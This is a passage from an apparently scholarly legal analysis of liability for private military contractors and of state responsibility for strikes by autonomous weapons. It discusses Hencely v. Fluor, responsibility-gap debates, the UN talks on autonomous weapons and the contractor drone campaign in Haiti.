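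The Supreme Court rejected this approach in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), decided on 22 April. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of the American company Fluor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had tried to question him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible. Fluor's supervisors had let the man sign out tools that he did not need for his job, and he used them to build the bomb. The base rules required an escort to keep him in constant view outside his workplace, but on the day of the attack nobody noticed for nearly an hour that he was missing.

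Lower courts had dismissed Hencely's negligence claim because it arose from combat activities. The Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas compared Fluor's contract to the one for the air conditioner. The military had told Fluor to hire Afghans and run services at the base, but had not told it to leave this man unsupervised. Thomas wrote that even if the federal government has a special interest in combat, that interest conflicts with an ordinary negligence claim only if one can reasonably regard the challenged action as the military's own conduct or decision (p. 44). A narrower combat defence may therefore survive, but being in a war zone under military command is no longer enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* notes that the Court also rejected a blanket bar based on the federal government's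 constitutional war powers.

Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that such a trial would put military decisions before a jury. Fluor planned to blame the Army, which had cleared a former Taliban member to work on the base. Because the Army is immune, Fluor might have to pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the Army was partly at fault (p. 59). The company can fairly object to that, but otherwise Hencely would have borne the whole loss. Contractors can also raise their prices to cover the risk, and Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) expected them to reconsider their pricing.

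Under the fourth defence, a contractor argues that a judge should not decide the case because it raises a political question, which the Constitution leaves to Congress or the President. The Fourth Circuit generally blocks a claim if the military directly controlled how the contractor did the work, or if a ruling would require judges to question sensitive military decisions. In a 2016 decision in the CACI case, however, the court held that judges must examine who was actually in control as well as what the contract provided, and that the doctrine does not protect conduct that was clearly unlawful at the time. *Hencely* was not about political questions, so contractors can still raise this defence.

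*Hencely* and *Cisco* came two months apart. *Hencely* made it easier for victims to bring ordinary state-law claims, such as negligence, against contractors in war zones, but *Cisco* ended nearly all claims based directly on international law. The Abu Ghraib plaintiffs had dropped their state-law claims and kept the ones based on international law.

Companies that work for other governments cannot count on immunity in American courts either. When WhatsApp sued the Israeli spyware company NSO Group for hacking its users, NSO argued that it was immune because it had acted for foreign governments. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that a private company cannot claim a foreign state's immunity.

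### Faulty software and a contractor's choice of settings

No court in these cases has applied the four defences to targeting software. The following analysis assumes that State A in the bus case is the United States and that the families sue Company B for negligence or a defective product. In one version, the software mistakes buses for military trucks because its developers trained it on too few pictures of buses. In the other, the software works as designed, but a Company B technician lowers the confidence level required for an attack from 90 to 60 per cent.

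| Defence | The software confuses buses with trucks | The technician lowers the confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful government instructions (*Yearsley*) | Fails unless the government authorised the flawed feature | Fails if the technician chose the level; may succeed if an officer lawfully ordered it |
| Government-approved design (*Boyle*) | Fails for a standard product or if the specifications gave only an accuracy target | Fits badly, because the complaint is about use; may apply if the level was part of an approved design |
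| Combatant activities (after *Hencely*) | Fails unless the flaw reflects a military decision | Fails if the choice was the company's own |
| Political question | Stronger if the families attack the decision to use the system, weaker if they attack the training data | Depends on who actually controlled the setting |

The closest ruling on a software flaw came after hackers stole personnel records by breaking into the systems of the US government's personnel office and of KeyPoint, a company that carried out background checks for it. In 2019 the appeals court in Washington refused to let KeyPoint rely on the government's immunity, because KeyPoint had not claimed that the government directed it to design its system with the alleged security flaws. A developer that trained its software on poor data would face the same difficulty, since governments do not normally ask for software that fails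 to recognise objects such as buses.

*Boyle* is harder to apply to software that learns from examples. An official could approve or reject a drawing of the helicopter's hatch. Nobody writes down how a trained system distinguishes a bus from a truck, so the government is more likely to approve a test result, such as 95 per cent accuracy on a set of images. Like the cooling capacity in the air conditioner example, such a figure would give the company little protection. If the company disclosed that the system often misidentified buses and officials approved that version anyway, the company could argue that the government had knowingly accepted the danger, though it would still have to show that the specifications were precise.

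Approval also requires some actual review. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), a federal appeals court held that an official who merely signs off on a contractor's design has not approved it under *Boyle*. If Company B delivered the software with a default level of 60 per cent and an officer clicked "accept" without knowing what the number meant, the families could argue that the choice was still the company's. If the officer had compared error rates at several levels before choosing 60, the decision would look like the military's own.

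The political question defence may be more useful to a software company than it was to CACI. Torture is always unlawful, so the Fourth Circuit could hold that the military's control was irrelevant. A strike on a bus may be an honest mistake, and a negligent programmer has not necessarily violated international or criminal law, so the exception for clearly unlawful conduct might not apply. The families would do better to sue over a specific error in the training data, because a judge is more likely to regard the decision to use such a system in a city as a military judgment.

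Secrecy could defeat the claim even if all four defences fail. In the CACI case, the government withheld the interrogators' identities and the detailed interrogation plans, and some witnesses testified by telephone under false names. The case could continue because the prisoners could describe what had happened to them. Survivors of the bus strike could describe the explosion, but they would not know the confidence level or who had set it. If the government withheld the system's logs as state secrets, the families might be unable to prove their case.

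### How a victim can lose against both the state and the company

The more closely a government controls a contractor, the easier it is to attribute the contractor's conduct to the state, and the more likely the company is to have a defence if it is sued. At its trial, CACI relied on organisation charts and orders that showed its interrogators were under Army command. A government suing the United States over those interrogators could have used the same documents to argue that the United States was responsible for their conduct.

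CACI argued that its interrogators were "borrowed servants", meaning that the Army had effectively become their employer and should be responsible for what they did. During deliberations, the jury asked whether control meant "full control or some control". The judge told the jurors to decide whether the Army alone, or both the Army and CACI, had the power to control the interrogation work. They rejected the defence. The appeals court approved that instruction in its March opinion, which no longer has legal force. The instruction still shows that a court can hold a company liable even when the military also had power over its staff.

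The tests for state and company responsibility also differ in what must be controlled. Effective control concerns the whole operation in which the violation occurred, while *Yearsley* and *Hencely* concern only the particular conduct that the victim complains about. If an American officer directs Company B's mission over the city but leaves the confidence level to the technician, the strike could be attributable to the United States and the company could still be liable for the setting. The families would then have a good legal argument against both.

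Before April 2026, victims could have lost their arguments against both the company and the state on the same facts. Under *Saleh*, general military command over combat activities was enough to protect the company, but it would not have met the effective control test for state responsibility. *Hencely* removed most of the situations in which both arguments would fail.

The conflict is also weaker when the state's responsibility does not depend on control. GEO's detention centre resembles the International Law Commission's example of a private prison. If American law gave GEO its powers over detainees, its work rules could be attributable to the United States under Articles 5 and 7, even if GEO exceeded its instructions. Exceeding them would, however, deprive GEO of the *Yearsley* defence.

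At the other extreme, the government orders the exact act. If an officer tells Company B to strike the bus and the order is lawful under American law, the company may be protected, leaving the families with a claim against a state they cannot sue. An unlawful order gives the company less protection. In 1804 the Supreme Court held a navy captain, George Little, personally liable for seizing a Danish ship under orders, because the orders went beyond what Congress had authorised. Kagan's opinion in the GEO case likewise limits *Yearsley* to lawful conduct. It remains unsettled whether a contractor would lose the defence if the order violated the law of armed conflict, at least for a strike by an autonomous weapon.

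A victim can still lose claims against both the company and the state, because no single court is likely to hear both. CACI tried to bring the United States into its case to share the cost, and the appeals court held in March that the government was immune. A company can therefore blame the military in one court while the state blames the company before an international tribunal, and neither decision binds the other court. In the bus case, an American judge might refuse to hear the claim because it would mean questioning the military's decision to use the software. The United States could then tell an international tribunal that its officers had made a reasonable mistake. Both arguments could succeed even though they rest on different views of who was at fault.

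The men who sued over their abuse at Abu Ghraib had unusually strong arguments against both the United States and the contractor CACI. Military police had carried out the abuse, so it was attributable to the United States whether or not the government controlled CACI, and a jury had found CACI liable. But the United States was immune from their suit, and they lost the verdict against CACI because the law on foreigners' claims changed.

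## Whether a machine's action can be a state's act, 2012 to 2026

A court could name and question the guards who abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib. If one of Company B's drones picks out the bus by itself, it is harder to say who acted, and some writers doubt that anyone did. The families would have to settle whether anyone acted, and who, before they could argue about whether the company was acting for State A.

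### The claim that nobody is to blame

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of the claim in his 2007 article "Killer Robots". He imagined a weapon that learns from experience and then commits a war crime. Its programmers could not predict what it would learn, and may have warned the army of the risk. The officer who sent it out did not choose the victims. Sparrow thought it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the officer, and pointless to punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. He believed that an army can fight justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

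Human Rights Watch took up the argument in 2012, when it called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. "Mind the Gap", which it published with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic in 2015, argued that operators and commanders would usually lack the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires. It also argued that victims who sued a manufacturer would face military immunity and would struggle to prove that a complex product was defective. Writers on the subject usually call this problem a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias used in a 2004 article about learning machines.

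All of these defendants are people or companies. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska 2022) points out that Human Rights Watch accepted in 2015 that responsibility could be assigned "relatively easily" to the state that used the weapon. Human Rights Watch still wanted a ban, because it thought that punishing individuals was necessary to deter crimes and give victims justice. The best-known argument for a gap is therefore mainly about individual guilt, and someone can accept it and still think that State A is responsible for what happened to the bus.

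### Whether states face the same problem

Magdalena Pacholska argues that military AI raises no unique problem for state responsibility. The decision to use a weapon is the state's act because the member of the armed forces who makes it is a state organ. The law of armed conflict places its duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack, even when a machine carries out the last steps.

Writers who disagree start from the rule that a state can act only through human beings. Pacholska cites a 2016 article by J.-G. Castel and Matthew Castel for the view that a state is not responsible for what a fully autonomous machine does unless the state has direct and effective control over it. The international lawyer Jaemin Lee treats the question as unsettled. Rohit Gupta quotes him in *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) as saying that the answer depends on what lawyers finally decide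 AI is. If systems become independent enough for the law to treat them as persons, Lee thinks it would be hard to hold owners responsible for actions they neither knew about nor controlled.

Part of this disagreement arises because the writers are discussing different machines. Pacholska distinguishes between weapons that select targets from a class people have defined in advance and weapons that could change their own operating rules and that nobody could stop during an attack. She wrote in 2022 that no weapon of the second kind existed and that many military experts thought the idea pure fantasy. The Castels' article is about artificial superintelligence, and Lee, too, is worried about systems that have outgrown human control. The drones in the bus case select their own targets, but people specified what kind of vehicle to look for and where. The sceptics might well accept that State A's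 officers would have acted for the state if they had launched the drones themselves.

Recent work mostly supports Pacholska on the weapons that armies use now. In *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* (2026), Zigane writes that AI leaves the two elements of a wrongful act unchanged and that violations by an army using AI are attributable to its state. Nayak, Malik and colleagues reach the same conclusion about cyber operations in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026). They argue that if a military cyber command fields a program, what the program does is the state's conduct, whether a person or a machine performed the act. They see autonomy as complicating only the responsibility of individuals.

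Their conclusion is probably right, but they skip a step. A court can attribute to the state the officers' decision to release the program, because the officers are members of the cyber command and the program is not. Writers often leave this step out because it is so easy in most military cases.

### Boutin's four scenarios

Boutin looks for the human conduct that contributed to a violation. She argues that as machines do more, the conduct that matters shifts from the operator's to that of commanders, officials and developers. She works through four scenarios.

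In the simplest case, the operator has real control. Boutin's example is software that recognises objects and helps a person who can also see the scene. If a pilot's screen labels the bus as a military truck, but the pilot has a clear view of the street and fires anyway, attribution rests on what the pilot did. He still made the decision to fire, even though the software may explain his mistake.

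The next scenario is a system that acts by itself once activated, such as an air defence gun in automatic mode. An operator may still be able to abort an attack, but has very little time and only a limited idea of what is happening. Boutin considers this power to override practically meaningless. Attribution depends instead on the people who decided to deploy and activate the system and set the limits within which it could fire.

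The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, is a real example from cyber operations. It needed human help to get into the computers of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Once inside, it manipulated data without real-time instructions from its creators, according to *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021). If a claimant could prove who had ordered the worm's release, that order would be the act to attribute.

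Boutin's next scenario is harder because a person formally makes each decision. The software suggests a target, and the operator accepts or rejects it. Attribution can rest on the operator's approval if the operator can really assess the suggestion. If the approval is only nominal, Boutin thinks it is safer to base attribution on the decisions of the officials who chose the system and how much supervision it needed.

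An accident in the Iraq war shows why it helps to look beyond the operator. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing its two crew. A British military inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile and that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The criteria for recognising such missiles were also broader than the threat from Iraq required. The crew's decision to fire was an American act in any event. But whoever chose those criteria had done so long before, with no missile apparently on its way, and had far more opportunity to prevent the deaths.

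In the last, hypothetical scenario, an AI system becomes so independent that the decision to deploy it has only a vague connection with what it later does. Boutin accepts that human conduct might then be too remote to support attribution. Gupta takes this to mean that the state would not be responsible, but Boutin goes on to consider another way of attributing the harm, and her general conclusion is that there is no responsibility gap for states.

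Gupta considers causation irrelevant to state responsibility and mainly criticizes Boutin for relying on it. Pacholska also says that a claimant need not prove a causal link. They are right about attribution, since the International Law Commission bases it on legal criteria, such as a soldier's official status, and not on factual causation alone. But claimants must still say which act broke which rule, and an operator's act is a poor choice if the operator could not have changed the outcome.

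Causation matters again when victims seek compensation, because a state must repair only the injury its wrongful act caused. In 2007 the International Court of Justice awarded no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia would have averted it by doing its duty. Families who prove only that State A tested its drones badly may similarly have to show that better tests would have saved the passengers.

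Boutin's approach has a different weakness. Every machine's action follows from some human choice if one goes back far enough, so a search for human conduct will almost always find some, but that conduct may be lawful. An official's decision to buy a well-tested drone is State A's act, yet it does not help the families unless buying or using that drone broke a rule.

### Treating the machine as an agent

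Boutin considers treating her hypothetical independent AI system as the state's agent. If the system acted under State A's instructions, direction or control, its conduct could fall within Article 8, and nobody would have to look for a human decision behind the strike. She finds this idea troubling because it assumes that AI systems can be independent agents with a degree of subjectivity, which lends support to the disputed view that they could have moral agency or legal personality. She would prefer the law to preserve the role of humans.

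The theory also has a technical flaw. Boutin suggests that Article 7, the rule on disobedience, might help, but that rule does not cover those connected to the state only through Article 8. The theory would therefore be least useful when a system does something nobody in the government wanted, which is the situation it is supposed to deal with.

Pacholska proposes a version that avoids this problem. She would read Article 4 as though it referred to "organs or agents", a phrase that appears often in the International Law Commission's commentary, and count a weapon that can change its own rules as an agent. Because the weapon would be treated like an organ, its disobedience would not matter. She relies on a 1949 opinion in which the International Court described an agent of the United Nations as "any person through whom it acts". In her view, nothing in that definition rules out objects.

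Pacholska's reason is fairness to commanders. A complex weapon might pass its legal review and still attack civilians when an officer uses it in the conditions for which the army tested it. If the state is responsible only when the officer did something wrong, a court has to blame the officer to hold the state responsible. Pacholska would rather hold the state directly responsible for its weapon, though she acknowledges that this is a proposal for future law.

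Gupta replies that Pacholska and Samuli Haataja, who has written on autonomous cyber capabilities, show only that nothing forbids such a reading, without giving it a basis in existing law. The objection is fair, because the 1949 definition begins with the word "person" and the Court was discussing people working for the United Nations. Lee's similar suggestion, that an AI system could count as an "entity" or "organ" if a state delegated authority to it, has the same problem. Boutin's fear about personhood seems less serious here, because Pacholska limits her proposal to state responsibility and denies that it gives machines any moral status. The law already treats companies as persons for many purposes without implying that they have minds.

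It is less clear what the proposal would achieve. When a soldier shoots a civilian by mistake, a court can ask what he reasonably believed, but it can't sensibly ask that about a drone. If every mistaken strike counts as a breach, State A is strictly liable, meaning it must pay however careful it was. If the court instead asks whether a better drone would have recognised the bus, it is really judging the people who designed, tested and chose this one.

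States could agree to strict liability, and Boutin suggests that they should debate it, though it would require new rules. They have agreed to it for spacecraft, but no comparable treaty covers weapons. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object, or pays somebody else to launch it, is liable for damage the object causes on the ground, even if nobody proves fault. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada relied partly on the convention, and the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million.

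### Why attribution does not settle breach

Pacholska illustrates the difference between attribution and breach with a hypothetical case. An army fighting abroad protects its base with an automated gun that scans for armed people who approach and ignore warnings. One evening, villagers fleeing a rebel attack walk towards the base in the dark, carrying machetes to protect themselves.

Pacholska considers two versions of an attack by an autonomous gun. In the first, the commander asks human sentries to check the target, they wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and he authorises the gun to fire. In the second, the gun fires without anyone confirming the target. She attributes both attacks to the state but finds a breach only in the second. In the first, she assumes that the commander took every feasible precaution, so the deaths result from an honest and reasonable mistake, whether the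 software or the sentries misled him.

Pacholska's conclusion depends on a disputed reading of distinction, the rule that an army must direct its attacks only at military targets. Some scholars think a mistaken attack on civilians breaks the rule even if the mistake was reasonable. They point out that the treaty requires an attack on civilians to be wilful to count as a grave breach, but doesn't use that word in the basic rule. Pacholska replies that "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intent. She relies on a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a 2017 judgment of the English High Court and the official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States.

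She describes this support as modest, and the award is weaker than it may appear. The commission was deciding whether damage from shelling proved that Eritrea had targeted civilians deliberately or attacked indiscriminately. It was not considering gunners who had aimed at particular people they believed were soldiers. Payments to victims don't settle the matter either, since states often pay without admitting responsibility, even after clearly unlawful attacks.

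The families in the bus case can avoid this dispute by relying on the duty to take feasible precautions. They can also invoke the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which covers attacks with weapons that the attacker cannot aim at a specific military target or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. How they would use these rules depends on why the drone hit the bus.

Suppose a part breaks in flight and the drone crashes into the bus, though nobody directed an attack at it. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical failure as force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that excuses a state because it makes compliance impossible. Under Article 23, however, a state loses this excuse if its own conduct produced the situation or if it accepted the risk. State A could not use the excuse if its mechanics had skipped the inspection that would have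 revealed the crack in the part. A design flaw is a different case, and Pacholska thinks that overlooking one could sometimes breach the duty to review new weapons.

Now suppose that nothing broke, but the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a military truck. Calling the strike a malfunction would be misleading, because the software is performing as well as it ever did. State A could hardly call the error unforeseen either, because it knows the error rate from its own tests.

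The error rate does not make every use of the drone unlawful. Soldiers also misidentify vehicles, and the law requires only feasible care. But the number of mistakes depends heavily on how much traffic the drone sees. On a desert road with ten civilian vehicles a day, it would make a mistake about once every 20 days. In a city where it scans 2,000 a day, it would misidentify ten a day. A commander might reasonably use it in the desert, at least if he could warn traffic away. In the city he would need a further safeguard, such as a person who confirms each target. If that safeguard were feasible and he did without it, the families would have a strong claim under the rule on precautions.

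Their claim is even stronger if State A sent the drones over the city without testing them there, or knew about the ten mistakes a day and launched them with no safeguard. Boutin gives the decision to deploy a system without verifying its reliability as an example of human conduct that can contribute directly to violations. Pacholska goes further and endorses the view that people who cannot foresee that a weapon will attack only lawful targets cannot comply with the principle of distinction. That view makes more sense as a demand for good grounds to expect lawful results where the attack will happen. Taken literally, it would rule out almost every weapon, since no one can be certain where each shot will land.

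### What states have agreed in the UN talks

The main negotiations take place in Geneva, in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately. It decides by consensus, so any participating state can block a text.

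In the *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (GGE on LAWS, 2022), governments recognised that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including acts that may involve autonomous weapons (para. 19). They added that the humans responsible for planning and conducting attacks must comply with humanitarian law. The passage on states is almost circular, because it confirms that a wrongful act has the usual consequences but leaves open when a machine's action amounts to one. The sentence about humans is more useful, because it places the duties on people who make decisions before and during an attack, as Pacholska and Boutin do.

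According to Verfassungsblog, participants at a 2024 summit on military AI declared in their Blueprint for Action that humans remain responsible for using AI in the military domain and can never transfer that responsibility to machines.

The Geneva group worked on similar wording. Its *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a provisional draft dated 18 December, provided that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible at all times "for their decisions with regard to LAWS", throughout the weapon's life cycle. The word "decisions" fits Boutin's approach well, since a choice about training data or a purchase could matter as much as a launch. The draft also described humanitarian law as binding on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". That makes it hard to argue that a drone could itself break the law, although a state might still agree to answer for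 its drone as though it were an agent.

Other parts of the draft would prevent Boutin's hypothetical scenario from arising. Under the draft, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention, including by learning during the operation, and that people can deactivate it in time. The draft would also prohibit using a weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. That prohibition would help the families in the bus case more than the general statements on responsibility, because it would give them a specific obligation to invoke. But the group had agreed on the draft only provisionally, on the understanding that no part would be final until the whole was agreed.

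When the group met again in March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the sentence about machines but added that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. This is a sensible warning about nominal supervision, because a treaty that calls the approving officer responsible may draw attention away from the people who designed the procedure.

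On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a final report by consensus, with a set of elements for a possible instrument. The report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts had required the parts to be functionally integrated. The group's chair said the meaning was essentially the same, but Aurel Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). One sensor in a network might spot a vehicle, a program might confirm it and the nearest drone might fire, and the combination could change from one attack to the next. If Sari is right, the people whose decisions matter could also change with each attack, and the families would first need to find out which parts of the network had contributed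 to the attack in their case.

The International Committee of the Red Cross had urged governments in August not to weaken or narrow that definition, which it regards as the foundation for the other rules (ICRC, 2026). Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that its elements created no new legal obligations, according to a UN transcript of the session.

In November the convention's members failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. For now, the agreed language mainly helps courts interpret duties that states already have.

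### The soldier in most of these arguments

Nearly all of this scholarship assumes that soldiers or officials use the weapon. Pacholska needs little argument to attribute the automated gun's action to the state because the commander is "undoubtedly" a state organ. In Boutin's scenarios, military commanders and government officials make most of the decisions that matter, and their conduct is attributable to the state under Article 4. Nayak and colleagues also rely on Article 4, and they acknowledge that effective control is a demanding test when a state deploys a system through someone else.

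Zigane does consider users outside the state, but her example is an armed group that receives AI-enabled weapons from a foreign government. She thinks opaque algorithms and weaker human control make it extremely difficult to prove that the government directed the group's violations. She would therefore prefer the overall control test, which the International Court rejected for this purpose in 2007. If Company B's technician launches the drone, the families can use Boutin's method to find the human decision behind the strike, but the person who made that decision may not work for State A.

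## Companies that carry out force themselves, 2025 and 2026

Since March 2025, pilots have flown small drones loaded with explosives at suspected gang members in Port-au-Prince, Haiti's capital, and nearby towns. Reuters (2026), citing a Human Rights Watch study, reported that the strikes had killed more than 1,200 people by late January 2026. Haiti's government runs the campaign with Vectus Global, a private military company led by Erik Prince, the founder of Blackwater. This is probably the best-documented case of a company helping a government kill people with drones, but it is still unclear who flies the drones.

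The drones are remotely piloted and are not known to be autonomous in any important respect. The relatives of the dead therefore have to find out who the pilot was, who employed him and who told him to attack, whereas the families in the bus case have to trace a machine's choice back to a person.

### The prime minister's task force

Gangs control about 90 per cent of the capital. Shell (2026), in *Securing America's Near Abroad*, cites estimates that the main gang coalition has 12,000 to 20,000 members, while the police have roughly 12,000 officers for the whole country. In early 2025 the government set up a special unit, usually called the Task Force, to attack the gangs with drones.

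The UN's political office in Haiti, BINUH, says Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé created the unit. Shell says the Transitional Presidential Council did, which handed its powers to Fils-Aimé when it dissolved in February 2026. The difference doesn't affect attribution to the state, because both were state organs, but a lawyer looking for the unit's legal basis would need to know whose decree to request. The unit works outside the normal oversight of the national police, according to bne IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*.

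The company's contract is also obscure. In August, Coto (2025) reported in *Gang violence in Haiti is so bad* that Vectus would soon deploy nearly 200 people from various countries under a one-year deal. Prince would not say what Haiti was paying, according to The Star's *Trump ally Erik Prince plans to keep personnel in Haiti* (2025). If the year began around then, the deal would have run out by autumn 2026 unless the parties extended it, but the contractors were still at work in December. Families who complain about a later strike would need the agreement in force on the day it happened.

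Vectus has also taken part in helicopter attacks. *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs* (Paton Walsh and Hu, 2026) describes an operation in the hills south of the capital in which foreign contractors manned helicopters that attacked gang positions while drones exploded nearby.

### Who flies the drones

Published accounts disagree about who operates the drones. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that Prince's team had been operating them since March, according to an extract in Small Wars Journal (2025). Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026), an investigation published on 2 December, also describes foreign contractors carrying out the bombing, alongside some Haitian police. But *Haiti’s Vectus Gamble*, an article from a University of Miami law review, describes contractors who trained local police to target gangs with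 drones. BINUH's account falls between these, attributing the attacks to the task force and describing Vectus as supporting it.

These accounts could all be true of different months or different crews. A company may have flown the drones itself at first and then trained police officers to take over, or the two may share the work, with an officer choosing the target and a contractor steering. The legal position differs in each case. In *Haiti*, a May 2026 statement, Amnesty International asked the authorities to clarify who operates the drones and under what legal framework, both of which the families would need to know.

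Identifying the attacker became harder in late October 2026, when a Salvadoran military expedition arrived in Haiti with its own explosive drones. The Gang Suppression Force, a multinational force that the UN authorised to help the police, told Il Post that it uses drones only for reconnaissance. If a drone hit someone's house in November, that person would first have to show that the drone belonged to the task force, because an attack by Salvadoran soldiers would raise the separate question of whether El Salvador or Haiti is responsible for their actions.

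### What the casualty counts can prove

Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed and 738 injured in 141 operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who were reportedly not members of criminal groups, according to the extract in Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026). The Pioneer's *Human Rights Watch details deaths by drone attacks in Haiti* reports that attacks rose to 57 between November and late January, from 29 in the previous three months. The deadliest operation killed 57 people.

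Most of these figures come from other organisations. Human Rights Watch (2026) says it based its map of the strikes on attacks that organisations operating in Haiti had reported. Its researchers also spoke to residents and analysed seven videos, four of which they could locate in Port-au-Prince. This method is sensible in a city where visiting the site of a strike can be fatal. It provides good evidence of a large campaign but much weaker evidence about any one of the 141 operations, and a claimant relying on effective control would need evidence about a specific operation.

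It is also unclear from the count who most of the dead were. Subtracting the 60 people reportedly outside criminal groups leaves 1,183, but nobody has shown that all of them belonged to gangs. Relatives and gang members told Il Post that the drones have killed hundreds of civilians. Gang members have an obvious reason to describe their dead as civilians, but the organisations that compile the figures cannot easily check who belonged to a gang, particularly in a neighbourhood where gangs control who comes and goes.

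The UN human rights office also counted 60 people killed who had no gang ties, and it reported the same number of injured, 49. But its count covers helicopter fire as well as drones and divides the dead into 47 adults and 13 children. Because the totals match despite these differences, both organisations probably drew on much the same reports and sorted them differently, so a court should be wary of treating the counts as independent.

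Accounts of one attack give different death tolls. On 20 September 2025 a drone exploded outside a recreational complex in the Simon Pelé neighbourhood, where a gang leader was giving presents to children. Human Rights Watch found that it killed nine children and one other person outside the gang, according to Common Dreams. The UN human rights office, apparently describing the same attack, reported that four children playing in the street had died. Small Wars Journal cites a Médecins Sans Frontières count of 13 dead, including three children. Human Rights Watch located the attack on a satellite image, so the place is not in serious doubt. The families of the dead children could probably prove their own losses whichever total is right.

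The count of 141 operations may understate the number of drones used. Il Post divides the deaths by about 140 and gets nearly nine per drone, which it considers high because a similar drone in Ukraine usually kills one person. Crowded streets may explain part of the difference. But Paton Walsh and Hu report more than 2,000 strikes between March 2025 and October 2026, which suggests that an operation often involves several drones. If so, each drone killed far fewer people on average, and the campaign involved more pilots and launch decisions than the count of operations implies.

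BINUH found that drones killed or injured 69 people outside the gangs between January and March 2026, including five children. Two girls aged seven and nine were seriously hurt when a drone fell into the courtyard of their home. Security operations of all kinds, including police ground raids, killed 1,149 people in those three months, 196 of whom had no gang ties. In early October the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, said that 5,700 people had been killed or injured in Haiti in 2026, more than half of them in connection with security operations. Neither he nor BINUH attributed all of those casualties to drones, and outsiders often cannot tell whether Vectus took part in a ground raid.

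### Which route leads to Haiti

If the mother of a child killed in Simon Pelé brings a claim against Haiti, she may have several routes to attribution, and the evidence she needs depends on the route.

| Route | What she would have to show | Evidence that would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, state organ | A Haitian official or police officer ordered the strike or flew the drone | Duty rosters, radio recordings, names of the people watching the video |
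| Article 5, empowered company | Haitian law gave Vectus power to use force, and the company was using it | The decree that set up the task force, the contract, the rules on when to fire |
| Article 8, instructions or control | The government instructed the contractors to carry out the operation, or directed or controlled it | Target lists, approvals for each operation, messages between officials and pilots |
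| Article 11, adoption | The government clearly accepted the strike as its own afterwards | Official statements, or videos that the government released with a claim of responsibility |

Article 4 is her best route. If a police officer gave the order, the strike is Haiti's act even if a contractor steered the drone. She can also challenge the prime minister's decisions, because he is a state organ too. If he approved a policy of killing suspected gang members whether or not they threatened anyone at the time, that policy could breach the right to life, and she would not need to prove who flew the drone on 20 September. Prince described the approach openly to Paton Walsh and Hu: "Wars are won by taking significant numbers of enemy manpower off the battlefield." His words are evidence of the company's aim, but she would still need evidence that the prime minister had agreed to it.

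If the claimant could satisfy Article 5, Haiti would be responsible even for a contractor who ignored his orders. But Haiti's constitution recognises only the army and the police as public forces and forbids any other armed corps on the country's territory, so the government could argue that no law had given Vectus legal authority or could have done so. That defence is awkward, because if the task force is lawful as part of the police, it is a state organ and the claimant can rely on Article 4. Otherwise, the government has to explain why the prime minister set up a unit that the constitution prohibits.

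The government might try to separate the police officers in the unit from the contractors who support it. The claimant can answer that argument with Article 8 if they can prove who chose the target. An instruction to attack the gang leader at the complex would probably be enough. The children died because they were near him, and harm to people beside the intended target is a clear example of conduct incidental to a mission.

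Article 11 would help her only if officials had claimed this particular strike, and not merely boasted that drones are defeating the gangs.

The claim would be hardest to make if a Vectus employee chose the target from his own video, flew the drone and told the police afterwards. A general contract to fight gangs might not amount to an instruction to carry out that operation, and Haiti could deny controlling it. Even then, creating the unit, hiring the company and letting it fly armed drones over a crowded city were the government's own acts. I think a court would be reluctant to let Haiti escape responsibility for the strikes altogether, though it might base its judgment on those earlier decisions rather than on the launch.

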